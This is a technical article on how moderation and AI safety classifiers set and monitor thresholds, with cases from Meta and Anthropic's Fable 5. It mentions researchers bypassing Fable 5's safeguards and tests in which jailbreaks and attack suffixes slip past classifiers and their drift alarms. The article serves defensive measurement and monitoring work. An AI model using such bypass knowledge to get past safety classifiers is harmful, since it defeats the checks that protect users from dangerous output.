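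Standard bounds for independent samples don't apply here, because earlier labels set the threshold and the threshold affects which inputs get labels. Vishwakarma and colleagues show that each new error in the estimate averages zero given the earlier data, which lets them use a bound that doesn't require independence. The guarantee requires stable traffic, correct labels and few extreme scores. Under these conditions, the rule stays within its limit with probability at least 1 − δ once it has seen enough unfamiliar inputs. The time it needs to find its first usable threshold is roughly proportional to 1/(limit)², so halving the limit makes the wait about four times as long.

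In the running moderation example, a recall target of 95% would put the threshold at about 1.86, and the classifier would flag 950 harmful and 3,150 benign requests a day. Checking 20% of the unflagged requests would require another 19,000 labels a day. Cutting p, the fraction checked, to 1% would reduce that to about 960, but each harmful request found this way would then count as 100, and the margin would be about 2.2 times as wide.

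Vishwakarma and colleagues considered the constants in the proven margin too pessimistic, so their experiments used smaller ones, tuned on simulated coin tosses, with δ set to 20%. The good results are therefore evidence for the tuned rule, which the proof doesn't cover. With the tuned constants, the rule found its first usable threshold after about 350 unfamiliar inputs. With the proven constants and 1,000 candidate thresholds, it would need roughly 17,000. At a prevalence of 1%, people would then have to label about 1.7 million requests before the system made any decision alone.

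The tuned rule kept to the 5% limit on stable data, while a fixed threshold that accepted 95% of familiar inputs far exceeded it. A version of the rule using Hoeffding's inequality, a conservative bound valid only for a single check, also kept to the limit but improved its threshold more slowly. Getting close to the best threshold took much longer than finding a usable one. The rule took about 40,000 inputs on average to come within 1 point of the limit when 20% of inputs were unfamiliar, and about 93,000 when 2.5% were.

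### What happens when the traffic shifts

A rule that limits misses responds to different changes than a precision rule does. If harmful requests become rarer but otherwise look the same, as in case A, the same share of them passes, so the rule's target threshold doesn't change. If users reword harmful requests, as in case B, a larger share passes and the rule flags more, whereas a precision rule would flag less.

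The rule can be slow to respond to such a change because old data outweigh new. Vishwakarma and colleagues tested this by making unfamiliar inputs look slightly more familiar from the 50,000th input onwards. When the rule used its whole history, it exceeded the limit for a long time. It adapted faster when restricted to the latest 5,000 unfamiliar inputs than to the latest 10,000. But the smaller window's margin can't shrink below about 1.5 points, compared with 1.1 for the larger one, so the rule has to aim further below the limit and send more of the familiar inputs to people. In the running example, 5,000 harmful requests take at least five days to arrive.

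In another version, the rule flags a change once its estimate minus the margin exceeds the limit. It then empties the window and sends everything to people again. This stops the errors at once but causes a surge in reviewing. The limit is not guaranteed to hold between the shift and its detection.

*ASAT*, the follow-up mentioned earlier, updates the scoring function as well as the threshold (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, *Adaptive Scoring and Thresholding with Human Feedback for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2025; journal version in Transactions on Machine Learning Research, 2026). It retrains the function each time people have found enough new unfamiliar inputs, initially after every 100. It then discards the threshold learned in training and computes a new one with a bound like the one above, widened to allow for the number of retrainings.

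On stable image data, *ASAT* kept misses below 5%. It initially accepted fewer familiar inputs than the fixed scoring function because of its wider margin, but later accepted more, by over 40% in some tests. These results call for some caution because the method estimates its error rate on inputs it has also trained on, which can make the estimate too low. After a shift, *ASAT* initially exceeded the limit by more than the fixed version did, because it had specialised in the old unfamiliar inputs, but it recovered quickly.

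In moderation, wrong labels could make either method fail, because weighting multiplies reviewers' mistakes as it does in an audit. In the example with 95% recall, if reviewers marked 1% of benign requests as harmful, the estimate would be about 1,000 misses a day instead of the actual 50, and the rule would flag far more of the traffic in response.

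## How Meta and Anthropic changed when their classifiers act

Meta and Anthropic have both changed how readily their classifiers act and have published some of the results. People decided on all of the changes described here, and no public evidence suggests that either company used an automatic rolling rule. These two cases aren't a test of a precision rule, but they show what followed each change and which errors each company measured.

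### Meta's emergency thresholds of October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel responded with a military campaign in Gaza, violent and graphic posts surged on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both, lowered the scores at which its classifiers remove content automatically. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up in 2020 and whose rulings on individual posts bind the company, described the change two months later. The change covered the classifiers for four policies (violent and graphic content, hate speech, incitement to violence, and bullying) and applied to content from Israel and Gaza in every language.

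The change, which Meta intended to be temporary, made the company less likely to miss violating posts, particularly where reviewers were scarce, and more likely to remove harmless ones. The Board gave no figures for either effect. Meta also lowered thresholds for milder actions. BNN Bloomberg reported in October 2023 that Meta would more readily withhold posts from recommendations and make potentially offensive comments less visible.

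The only published threshold values come from the press. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), a Wall Street Journal story by Schechner, Horwitz and a colleague, reported that managers had made the filters on Instagram comments stricter twice, the second time only for the Palestinian territories. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, citing the Journal, reports that Meta first lowered the threshold in the region from 80% to 40%. That worked well enough in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but violent comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories, so Meta lowered the threshold there to 25%. The Board's account mentions only Israel and Gaza, perhaps because it describes a different set of changes.

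If the scores were calibrated, Meta's weighing of errors could be inferred from these thresholds. At 80%, a miss counts as a quarter as bad as a mistaken removal, at 40% as one and a half times as bad, and at 25% as three times as bad. But scores that were calibrated before the attack would not stay calibrated during a surge. If the ratio of harmful to harmless comments rose sixfold while each kind looked the same as before, a comment scoring 40% would have an 80% chance of being harmful. Meta could then have halved the threshold from 80% without accepting any more risk of error per comment. Lowering it to 25% on the same terms would require a twelvefold rise. Ynetnews mentions a five- to tenfold increase in comments but doesn't say how many were harmful, so it isn't clear how much of the change was due to the surge and how much to a greater tolerance for mistakes.

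The calculation also assumes that the classifier works equally well everywhere, but the Journal reported that Meta's automated tools had struggled with the Palestinian Arabic dialect. If a classifier scores harmless comments in one dialect too high, lowering the threshold for that dialect's speakers removes more of those comments.

Meta told the Journal that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke its rules, and that it needed a lower threshold there to match the results in other regions. In effect, people were adjusting the threshold based on how much harm remained, as in Tessa and colleagues' simulation. This can lead to very different treatment of harmless users in different regions. In the running example, 309 harmful requests a day pass at a threshold of 3.0. Suppose another region sends three times as many harmful requests, 3,000 out of 100,000, and the operator wants no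 more than 309 to pass there too. The threshold must fall to about 2.24, which raises the false positive rate from 0.135% to 1.27%. A harmless user in that region is about nine times as likely to lose a post. An operator who weighed errors the same way in both regions would also lower the threshold, but only to about 2.7.

The Journal quoted a Meta employee who objected that the company's words and actions were "completely opposed", since Meta had pledged to apply its policies equally around the world. The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* cited leaked documents showing that an engineer had worried about introducing a new bias against Palestinian users. Meta confirmed to the BBC that it had moderated Palestinians' Instagram comments more strictly, and said this was necessary to respond to a spike in hateful content.

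### What the Oversight Board found

On 19 December 2023 the Oversight Board published rulings on two posts that Meta had removed. *Al-Shifa Hospital* concerns an Instagram video of the aftermath of a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza, showing injured and lifeless people, including children. A classifier removed it as graphic content, and the system automatically rejected the user's appeal because the classifier's confidence was high. No person looked at the post at either stage. After the Board took up the case, Meta said it couldn't be sure that the video showed internal organs, which its rules prohibited, and restored it behind a warning screen.

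The Board suggested that the lower threshold may have made this kind of error more likely. But that change may not have caused this error, because a score high enough to reject an appeal might also have exceeded the old threshold. The written rule was also part of the problem. It banned every video of visible internal organs outside a medical setting, even though the policy's stated aim was to allow graphic content that raises awareness of war or human rights abuses. A classifier that had learned the rule perfectly would still have removed awareness-raising videos that showed internal organs, whatever its threshold.

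The automatic appeal also limits what Meta can learn about its mistakes. A person reviewing an appeal can assign a label that contradicts the classifier, but when the classifier's own score decides the appeal, the mistakes it is most confident about never show up as successful appeals.

The other ruling, the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, concerns a Facebook video of a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her. It was removed by a matching system, which compares each upload with a bank of videos that staff have already judged to break the rules, so the classifier thresholds did not affect the removal. Meta's policy at first banned all videos of the hostage-taking. From about 20 October it allowed them, behind a warning screen, when people shared them to inform others or condemn the attack. This exception covered only accounts in a programme that guarantees extra human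 review until 16 November, when Meta extended it to everyone. The Board thought Meta should have acted sooner. A precision figure covering those weeks would have mixed labels made under two policies.

To soften the effect of mistakes, Meta withheld the strikes that normally follow a removal by the matching system, which can accumulate and lead to account restrictions or suspension. The Board considered this helpful but not enough, because the posts were still removed. It accepted that a crisis can justify temporary limits on speech, but not that safety concerns justified erring towards removal of graphic posts that condemn or raise awareness of possible war crimes. It also pressed Meta again to publish the number of automated removals under each policy and the share that human reviewers later reverse.

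Meta welcomed the rulings but told the Associated Press that it would take no further action on the posts because it had already restored them (*Meta's Oversight Board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos*, 2023). According to the same article, appeals to the Board relating to the Middle East and North Africa nearly tripled in the weeks after 7 October. The increase could mean that Meta was making more mistakes, or that people were posting more and Meta was removing more at the same error rate.

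Other evidence of over-removal has similar limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases, from more than 60 countries, of what it considers censorship of content about Palestine. It notes that the cases may not be representative, so they show that many mistakes happened but not how often. The BBC compared engagement with news outlets' Facebook pages in the year before the attack and the year after. Engagement fell by 77% for 20 Palestinian outlets, rose by nearly 37% for 20 Israeli ones, and roughly doubled for 30 Arabic-language outlets based elsewhere. The gap is large, but engagement depends on recommendations and audience interest as well as on removals. Meta said that pages posting only about the war were more likely to be affected, and denied deliberately suppressing any voice.

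### When the old thresholds came back

As of 11 December 2023, Meta had not restored the thresholds to their earlier levels, and its later statements don't give a date for restoring them. Sissons's *Meta replies to UN Working Group on business & human rights letter* (2024), dated 29 August, lists the adjusted thresholds among Meta's temporary measures. In it, Meta acknowledged that such measures can limit harmless content and said it tries to limit how long they last, but it gave no end date. The following month, Meta (2024) reported on its progress with recommendations from an independent human rights review of its work in Israel and Palestine, and did not mention the thresholds.

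In December 2024 the BBC reported that Meta said it had reversed the policy changes it made at the start of the war, but the report gave no date for the reversal. Meta's human rights report for 2024 (Meta, 2025) says that the company discontinued "the temporary product changes introduced in 2023". Neither statement mentions the thresholds. If the changes described in both statements include the thresholds, Meta restored them between 11 December 2023 and the end of 2024, so an emergency setting lasted at least eight weeks and possibly more than a year. Meta published no expiry date for the setting. A later section discusses expiry dates as a safeguard.

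Meta also changed its content policy and how it assigned posts to reviewers over this period. In January 2024 it narrowed its ban on praising dangerous organisations, after complaints that its definition of praise was too broad. It also built a system that recognises Arabic dialects and sends posts to reviewers likely to understand them. Meta says this led to more review at higher precision and fewer enforcement errors in Sudan. These changes would make it hard to isolate the effect of restoring the thresholds, even if Meta had published monthly error rates for 2024.

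### Raising thresholds to cut mistakes

In January 2025 Meta announced that its automated systems would shift their focus to illegal content and severe violations, and that it would rely more on user reports for the rest. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the change to mistaken removals. In December 2024 the company was removing millions of pieces of content a day, and it estimated that one to two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excludes large-scale spam attacks.

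Meta switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes while it worked on improving them. It gave other classifiers additional signals to make them more accurate. It also required more confidence before removing content, by raising thresholds and sometimes adding layers of review. Meta said that by the end of March 2025, mistakes in the United States had halved compared with the last quarter of 2024.

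These steps differ in how many violations they let through. Additional signals can reduce mistakes without letting more violations through. Switching a system off prevents all of its mistakes but also all of its correct removals. Raising a threshold prevents some of each. In the running example, an operator could halve the 134 mistaken flags a day by raising the threshold from 3.0 to about 3.2. Precision would rise from 84% to 90%, but 75 more harmful requests would pass each day. Meta hasn't said how much each step contributed, so Meta's halving of mistakes doesn't by itself show whether its classifiers improved or acted less often.

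Some of the fall in mistakes probably came from Meta acting less often. Meta reported that across a range of policies it removed less content and caught a smaller share of it before users reported it. It also reported fewer appeals and fewer posts restored after appeal. Appeals tend to fall whenever a system removes less, as in the earlier complaint loop example, so the drop in appeals is weak evidence that the remaining removals were more accurate.

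Meta kept a stricter setting for teenagers and continued to hide some harmful content from them, such as bullying, without waiting for a report. The harm from missed content depends on who sees it, which a single threshold for everyone can't account for.

### How Meta measures precision

Meta published its first global precision figures in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). More than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026. The gain on Instagram looks real, but Facebook's precision may not have changed, since "more than 90%" could already have meant about 91%.

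Meta also reported that in the third quarter of 2025 it wrongly removed fewer than one in every thousand pieces of content that users produced. This is roughly the false positive rate, and it sounds much better than one removal in ten because it is a share of all content rather than of removals. Users produced hundreds of billions of pieces that quarter, so even a rate well below one in a thousand could mean tens of millions of wrongful removals.

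Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains the method. Reviewers label samples of content that Meta has already acted on, and the estimate is the share they confirm. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third breaks any tie. Meta describes the result as a 95% confidence range, but the overall figures it has published are single numbers. The measurement covers most enforcement actions.

Overall precision can also hide low precision in a small category. In *False Positive Volume* (2025), Meta notes that it acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter and fewer than 10 million pieces for violence and incitement. If it removed 300 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and 8 million pieces for incitement with 80% precision, overall precision would be 91.7%. If precision for incitement then fell to 40%, overall precision would drop only to 90.6%. Meta therefore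 measures precision separately by type of harm when it estimates the total number of wrongful removals. The headline figures of 91% and 92% don't show how accurately it removes violent or graphic posts.

### More graphic content on Facebook

Meta's other main measure is prevalence, the estimated share of content views that were of violating content. A violating post adds to prevalence according to how many views it gets before Meta removes it, so a post removed before anyone sees it adds nothing.

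For violent and graphic content on Facebook, prevalence has roughly tripled since the end of 2024:

| Period | Precision of removals | Graphic content, share of views on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 80–90%, implied by the December estimate | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | US mistakes halved | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
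| Q3 2025 | Above 90% Facebook, above 87% Instagram | Rose | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Q4 2025 | | 0.15–0.16% | |
| Q2 2026 | About 91% Facebook, 92% Instagram | 0.20–0.21% | "Real world events" |

The table shows that Meta made fewer mistakes while users saw more graphic content. For the first quarter of 2025, Meta attributes the rise of about 0.025 percentage points in the prevalence of graphic content both to more sharing and to its work on reducing mistakes, without saying how much each contributed. Prevalence stayed largely the same for most other types of violation. Bullying on Facebook rose slightly, which Meta attributed to a burst of sharing in March.

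The later rises are harder to interpret because Meta changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work in the third quarter of 2025, which affected how they labelled the samples behind the prevalence figures. Prevalence rose from about 0.09% to 0.155% between the first and last quarters of 2025, an increase of about 0.065 percentage points. Violations are so rare that a small change in labelling could explain the whole increase: reviewers would only need to mark as violating one sampled view in 1,500 that they would previously have passed. Meta's explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. Relabelling a set of old samples under the new standards would show how much of the rise came from the change.

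The labelling change could also have affected measured precision. Reviewers who find more violations in a sample of views will probably also confirm more removals, if they apply the same standards to both. Measured prevalence and precision would then rise together even if nothing on the platform had changed. Meta links the labelling change only to prevalence and doesn't say whether the precision samples went through the same process.

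Labelling explains less of the rise in the first half of 2026, because the new training was already in place. Prevalence rose by about a third on Facebook and by about half on Instagram, from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15%. Meta cites unnamed real-world events. Wars and disasters do produce more graphic footage, as in October 2023, but Meta has not published a figure that separates the effect of more posting from that of less effective removal.

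Adult nudity on Facebook, by contrast, fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08% over the same two quarters. Meta credits language models it deployed to catch violations its older systems had missed. Overall precision on Facebook did not fall noticeably over that period. This suggests that a better classifier can reduce the harm people see without the loss of precision that comes with a lower threshold, although a small category could have become less precise without changing the overall figure.

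### What the figures can't show without recall

Recall is missing, and it can't be calculated from precision. If Meta removes 1,000 posts and 910 of them violate its rules, precision is 91%. Recall is 70% if users posted 1,300 violating posts in total and 10% if they posted 9,100.

Prevalence gives a hint, because it would be much higher in the second case. But it depends on how much graphic content people post, how much of it Meta catches, and how many views each post gets before Meta catches it. Prevalence on Facebook rose by about a third in early 2026. Suppose for simplicity that removed posts get no views and missed posts all get the same number. The rise could then mean that people posted a third more graphic content while Meta caught the same share, or that they posted the same amount while the share Meta caught (its recall) fell from 70% to 60%, or from 90% to 87%. The thresholds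 may be fine if people posted more, but if recall fell, they may be too high, or the classifiers may have become worse at recognising such content.

Meta also publishes the percentage of the content it acted on that it found before anyone reported it. This percentage doesn't measure recall either, because it leaves out violations Meta never acted on. If a company removed 100 posts and had found 95 of them before anyone reported them, it would publish 95% whether it missed 10 other violating posts or 10,000.

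The Oversight Board raised the same problem in its 2024 statement on the phrase "From the River to the Sea". It asked how much legitimate political content Meta removes by mistake and how well Meta keeps harmful content out of people's feeds, and concluded that "without better access to Meta's data, it is hard to know". The precision figures published since then partly answer the first question. The second remains open, though Meta already has much of what it needs to answer it. Meta labels samples of viewed content to estimate prevalence, and it could do the same with posts that it left up. Together with the number of correct removals, those labels would give an estimate of recall for each policy.

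The figures don't include recall, so they don't show whether the 2025 changes did more good than harm. Meta has shown that it made fewer mistakes in the United States and has acknowledged that some additional graphic content came with the changes. It remains unknown how many violations users saw for each mistake avoided, or how severe those violations were.

### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic started from much lower thresholds. When it released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately set the safety classifiers to act on requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. A request about hacking had to look clearly safe to get through, and the margin was much larger than at any earlier launch. When a classifier acts, the user usually gets an answer from an older, less capable model rather than a refusal. Anthropic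 knew the low thresholds would annoy people, but chose them so that it could release the model's other abilities widely.

This resembles the threshold of 1.75 in the running example, chosen by an operator who considers a miss a hundred times as bad as a mistaken flag. That operator expects low precision, so a rule that corrected it would undo a deliberate decision.

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new classifier aimed at the reported technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the model returned the next day.

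Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. This figure is the recall for one technique, and doesn't measure how often other techniques succeed or how many harmful requests get through without any special technique. Tehabsim and colleagues' jailbreak tests showed that success against one form of attack may be a poor guide to success against another. Anthropic adds that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extremely strong, but it gives no error rates from those tests.

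The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how much more often. By Anthropic's account, the security benefit was modest, because the technique reached only into the safety margin, where requests are unlikely to be dangerous, and several less capable models could produce the same results. On those facts alone, it isn't clear that blocking the technique was worth the extra false alarms, but the model was offline at the time, and leaving the bypass open had consequences beyond the harm that the requests themselves could do.

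Misses differ greatly in how much harm they do, and a single recall figure doesn't show this. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would rate each bypass on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic has also opened a programme for security researchers to report bypasses of Fable 5. Unlike complaints about blocked requests, which reveal mistaken flags, these reports reveal misses. But they come from people who are looking for weaknesses, so the number of reports doesn't measure how often ordinary harmful requests get through.

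### Retraining the biology classifier

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon, and the people most likely to try know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. The block also affected people asking about lab results, symptoms or school biology. On 7 August Anthropic announced an update that, in its own testing, reduced biology-related fallbacks to a less capable model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable model.

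Anthropic got this result at least partly by retraining the classifier on revised rules. It rewrote the classifier's constitution, the set of rules that separates allowed content from safeguarded content, to describe harmless uses in detail. It also asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then created new training data from the revised rules. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether it also changed the threshold.

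The difference matters because raising a threshold only removes flags from the bottom of the existing ranking. Retraining can change the ranking. Suppose that 100 of the example's 100,000 daily requests are harmful and the threshold is 1.75. The classifier flags about 4,100 requests and misses four harmful ones. There are two ways to cut the flags by about 85%:

| | Mean score of harmful requests | Threshold | Flags a day | Harmful requests that pass |
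|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.5 | 1.75 | 4,098 | 4 |
| Raise the threshold only | 3.5 | 2.56 | 605 | 17 |
| Retrain, then raise the threshold | 4.3 | 2.56 | 619 | 4 |

Both changes would produce the same announcement about fallbacks, but the first lets through four times as many harmful requests, while the second lets through no more than before. Retraining doesn't always go so well. Training also produced Anthropic's new hacking classifier, which flagged more harmless requests.

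Rewriting the rules can also reduce fallbacks by changing what counts as a correct flag. If Anthropic previously intended to block a type of question that it now allows, some of the 85% reflects a narrower policy rather than a more accurate classifier. Both changes seem to have happened. Anthropic says the classifier became better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones (those with both beneficial and dangerous applications) and that the new rules exempt more harmless uses.

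An 85% cut in fallbacks leaves 15% of the original number. If requests that the new rules still restrict made up more than 15% of the old fallbacks, some must now get through; otherwise, the new classifier could in principle catch them all. The share may well have been below 15%, because at launch nearly every biology question triggered a fallback, including everyday health questions. Anthropic hasn't published the share, and the cut alone doesn't show how many of the blocked requests were dangerous.

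The announcement also doesn't give a miss rate. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. That could describe a classifier that misses one harmful request in a thousand or one in ten. This is a large range to leave open, given that the company had blocked almost all biology because a single miss could be catastrophic.

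## How to detect threshold drift in production

An operator can see every score and threshold change, and can pay reviewers to label any traffic it chooses. The threshold needs monitoring as much as the error rates do, because an automatic rule can move it a long way in steps too small for anyone to notice. In the running example, ten daily increases of 0.05 raise the threshold from 3.0 to 3.5 and lower recall from 69% to 50%.

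### What to record at each update

The log should let someone work out months later why the threshold moved. A typical entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Threshold before and after | 3.00, 3.07 |
| Value the rule proposed, before limits | 3.07 |
| Window | 500 flags, all from the previous day |
| Measured precision, with 95% interval | 77% (73% to 80%) |
| Time since the last update | 1 day |
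| Reviewer guideline version | 12 |
| Classifier version | 4.1 |
| Reason | Automatic rule |

Without the proposed value, a threshold stuck at its limit of 3.5 looks stable, even if the rule proposes a higher value every day. The interval shows whether chance could explain the move. Here it excludes the 84% target, so the fall in precision is probably real. The guideline and classifier versions help distinguish causes that can look identical in the data, such as a narrower policy and stricter reviewers.

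The log should also state which traffic the classifier ran on, since a threshold has no effect where the classifier is off. The Next Web reported an example in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### Distance, runs and flag rate

Comparing the current threshold with its launch value reveals slow movement that day-to-day comparisons miss. In the example of ten small rises, an alarm set at a distance of 0.3 from the launch value would go off on the sixth day, when recall had fallen to 58%. But the distance doesn't show whether a move was wrong. In case A, where harmful traffic became rarer, the rule raised the threshold by 0.5, and 0.4 of that was justified. When a new classifier version shifts the scores, the launch value is no longer comparable, so the operator has to measure from a new starting value.

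A run of moves in one direction is another warning sign, though runs also happen by chance. If each daily move were equally likely to go up or down, a year would contain one or two runs of eight or more. A rule that uses fresh labels each time should produce fewer such runs, because a chance rise makes the next move more likely to be a fall, while a rule that uses overlapping windows of labels produces more. The operator can simulate its own rule on unchanging traffic to find out how long an unusual run is. Checking for runs will still miss a single large jump or a threshold pinned at its limit.

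The flag rate takes no extra work to measure and responds within hours. It is easier to interpret if the operator also calculates what it would have been at the launch threshold, which separates a change in traffic from a change in the threshold. However, opposite changes can cancel out and leave the flag rate the same.

### When flag rate and precision both stay level

Suppose the number of harmful requests doubles to 2,000 a day, while new wording lowers their mean score from 3.5 to 2.6. At a threshold of 3.0, the classifier flags 689 harmful requests a day, compared with 691 before, and almost the same number of benign ones as before. Precision is still on target, so the rule doesn't change the threshold. But recall has halved to 34%, and 1,311 harmful requests a day get through instead of 309.

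The table compares this situation with launch and with cases A and B after the rule has responded. The reference set is a fixed collection of harmful requests gathered at launch. The operator rescores it with the current classifier and applies the current threshold. The audit column shows how many harmful requests reviewers would find, on average, among 500 unflagged requests that scored between 2 and 3.

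| Situation | Threshold | Flags a day | Precision | Recall on reference set | Harmful among 500 audited | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 3.0 | 825 | 84% | 69% | 51 | 69% |
| Less harmful traffic (case A) | 3.5 | 148 | 84% | 50% | 14 | 50% |
| Reworded requests (case B) | 3.38 | 225 | 84% | 55% | 77 | 19% |
| Twice as many, reworded | 3.0 | 821 | 84% | 69% | 133 | 34% |

Precision is the same in every row. Recall on the reference set changes whenever the threshold does, and sampling error can't cause the change because the items stay the same. But the set contains none of the new wording, so in case B it gives a recall of 55% when the true figure is 19%. When an audit finds new kinds of misses, the operator should add them as a separate, dated set and keep the old one for comparison with earlier months.

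Only the audit column separates case A from the two cases with reworded requests. Its count alone doesn't measure recall, because it also rises when people send more harmful requests of the usual kind. To estimate recall, the operator has to weight the audited misses as described earlier and compare them with the harmful requests the classifier flagged. Misses that score below 2 remain hard to count.

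### Running a frozen threshold silently

The operator can also keep the launch threshold for comparison. The system checks each score against both thresholds but uses only the live one to handle the request. The two thresholds give different results only for requests that score between them, so reviewers can concentrate on a sample of those requests.

In case B, 55% of the 217 requests a day in the band between 3.0 and 3.38 are harmful. In case A, 30% of the 160 requests a day in the band between 3.0 and 3.5 are harmful. By the earlier formula 1/(1 + λ), an operator who considers a miss as bad as 1.25 mistaken flags should flag a group of requests if more than 44% are harmful. The operator should therefore reverse the threshold rise in case B and keep it in case A. With 50 labels, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the operator needs around 200 labels to be confident that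 55% is above 44%.

This comparison can't reveal a problem if the traffic has changed but the live threshold hasn't moved. In the table's last row, both thresholds are at 3.0, so they always give the same decisions, and both miss two-thirds of the harmful requests. After a classifier update, the operator must either keep running the old version as well or find the score on the new version that gives the same recall on the reference set. Because users experience only the live threshold, the comparison doesn't show how they would have reworded their requests, or given up, under the frozen one.

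### A cumulative-sum alarm

Small, lasting changes are hard to see in daily figures. A cumulative-sum alarm, or *CUSUM*, adds up daily deviations from a baseline, after subtracting a small allowance for chance from each. It resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, so a long good period can't offset a later bad one.

Because the precision rule's corrections accumulate, its threshold is already a running sum of a similar kind, and a CUSUM on precision would largely repeat what the distance from launch shows. It is more useful to apply it to audited misses:

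new total = max(0, old total + harmful requests found − 51 − 5)

Here 51 is the expected daily count at launch and 5 is the allowance, half the rise the operator wants to detect. The alarm goes off when the total reaches 25.

Suppose that from day 4, new wording lowers the mean score of harmful requests from 3.5 to 3.25. Recall falls from 69% to 60%, but precision falls by only about two points, which is easy to mistake for chance. The expected audit count rises from 51 to 61. One possible run looks like this:

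| Day | Harmful among 500 audited | Count minus 56 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 47 | −9 | 0 |
| 3 | 58 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 60 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 57 | 1 | 7 |
| 6 | 66 | 10 | 17 |
| 7 | 59 | 3 | 20 |
| 8 | 63 | 7 | 27 (alarm) |

With these settings, the alarm detects a rise to 61 in five or six days on average, and chance alone triggers it about once in two years. An alarm based on single days would need a limit of about 73 to give as few false alarms, and would take about 15 days to detect the same rise.

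The baseline has to be accurate. If it is set at 51 but the true average at launch was 53, false alarms would come roughly every five months. The operator also needs a second total, with the signs reversed, to detect decreases.

### Alarms that need no labels

Audits take time and money, so an alarm based on scores alone would be valuable. Leong ran the score alarm mentioned earlier on four safety classifiers. Each test stream had 500 benign prompts followed by 300 prompts of one other kind: paraphrases of harmful prompts, prompts in mixed languages, harmful passages inside long texts, real jailbreaks, or prompts with an attack suffix. Leong tested each classifier on each kind of change with two window sizes and 20 random seeds, for a total of 800 runs.

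The alarm compared the most recent 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 90% of the old scores and 50% of the new ones are below 0.1, the gap is at least 40 percentage points.

The alarm succeeded in 694 runs, or 86.8%. Leong counted a run as a success if the alarm went off after the change and did not go off on a matching stream with no change. All the failures were false alarms, since every changed stream set off the alarm at some point. With a window of 100, the alarm took an average of 39.7 prompts to detect the change.

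The detection delay varied with both the classifier and the kind of change. The switch to mixed languages took an average of 94 prompts to detect with Llama Guard 3 and 32 with a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, while the attack suffixes took 28 and 37, respectively. The long-text results are weak evidence about hidden harm because the test cut every text to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from two-thirds of them.

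False alarm rates on unchanged streams ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier. DeBERTa's rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on a mixture of ordinary conversation, code and creative writing, though no other classifier was tested this way. Recalibrating the alarm on representative mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. An alarm calibrated on a clean benchmark will therefore probably go off too often in production.

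Accuracy can collapse without a detectable change in scores. Leong took 22 harmful prompts whose attack suffixes had fooled DeBERTa and added them to a benign stream. DeBERTa gave most of them the low scores typical of benign prompts, and its alarm missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

The test streams also changed far more abruptly than most real traffic does. In the example where harmful requests double and their wording changes, they still make up 2% of traffic, and the cumulative score distributions before and after are never more than 0.74 percentage points apart. By the standard formula, distinguishing a gap that small from chance takes about 34,000 scores, or eight hours of traffic, so a window of 100 is far too small. If the operator compares only scores above 2, the gap widens to about 6 points, and about 530 such scores are enough, which the service receives in three and a half hours.

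A CUSUM may be better at detecting small, persistent changes. In Leong's simulation, the KS alarm detected changed prompts at least 80% of the time only once they made up 20% of traffic. CUSUM reached that rate at 4%, the lowest share tested, though it took about 930 prompts. The simulation started each alarm at the moment of the change, which no operator could do. On mixed benign traffic, CUSUM's false alarm rate was near 100% in one run and 6.6% in another run of nominally the same experiment. Leong couldn't reconcile the two results and makes no claim about how CUSUM performs on such traffic.

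### An automatic correction that failed silently

Leong also tested a way to respond to an alarm. The method trains a simple model to tell old prompts from new ones using the classifier's internal representations, then uses that model to give more weight to old labelled prompts that resemble the new traffic. It uses the weighted scores to recalculate a cut-off for conformal prediction sets, with a target coverage of 90%.

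For three of the four classifiers, the model used to compare old prompts with new traffic told them apart perfectly, so every old prompt got the minimum weight of 0.1. When all the weights are equal, the method does no reweighting, but it still returns a cut-off without an error message. On paraphrased prompts, the share of Llama Guard's prediction sets that contained the right label had fallen by 71.5 percentage points, and the correction recovered only 1.5 points.

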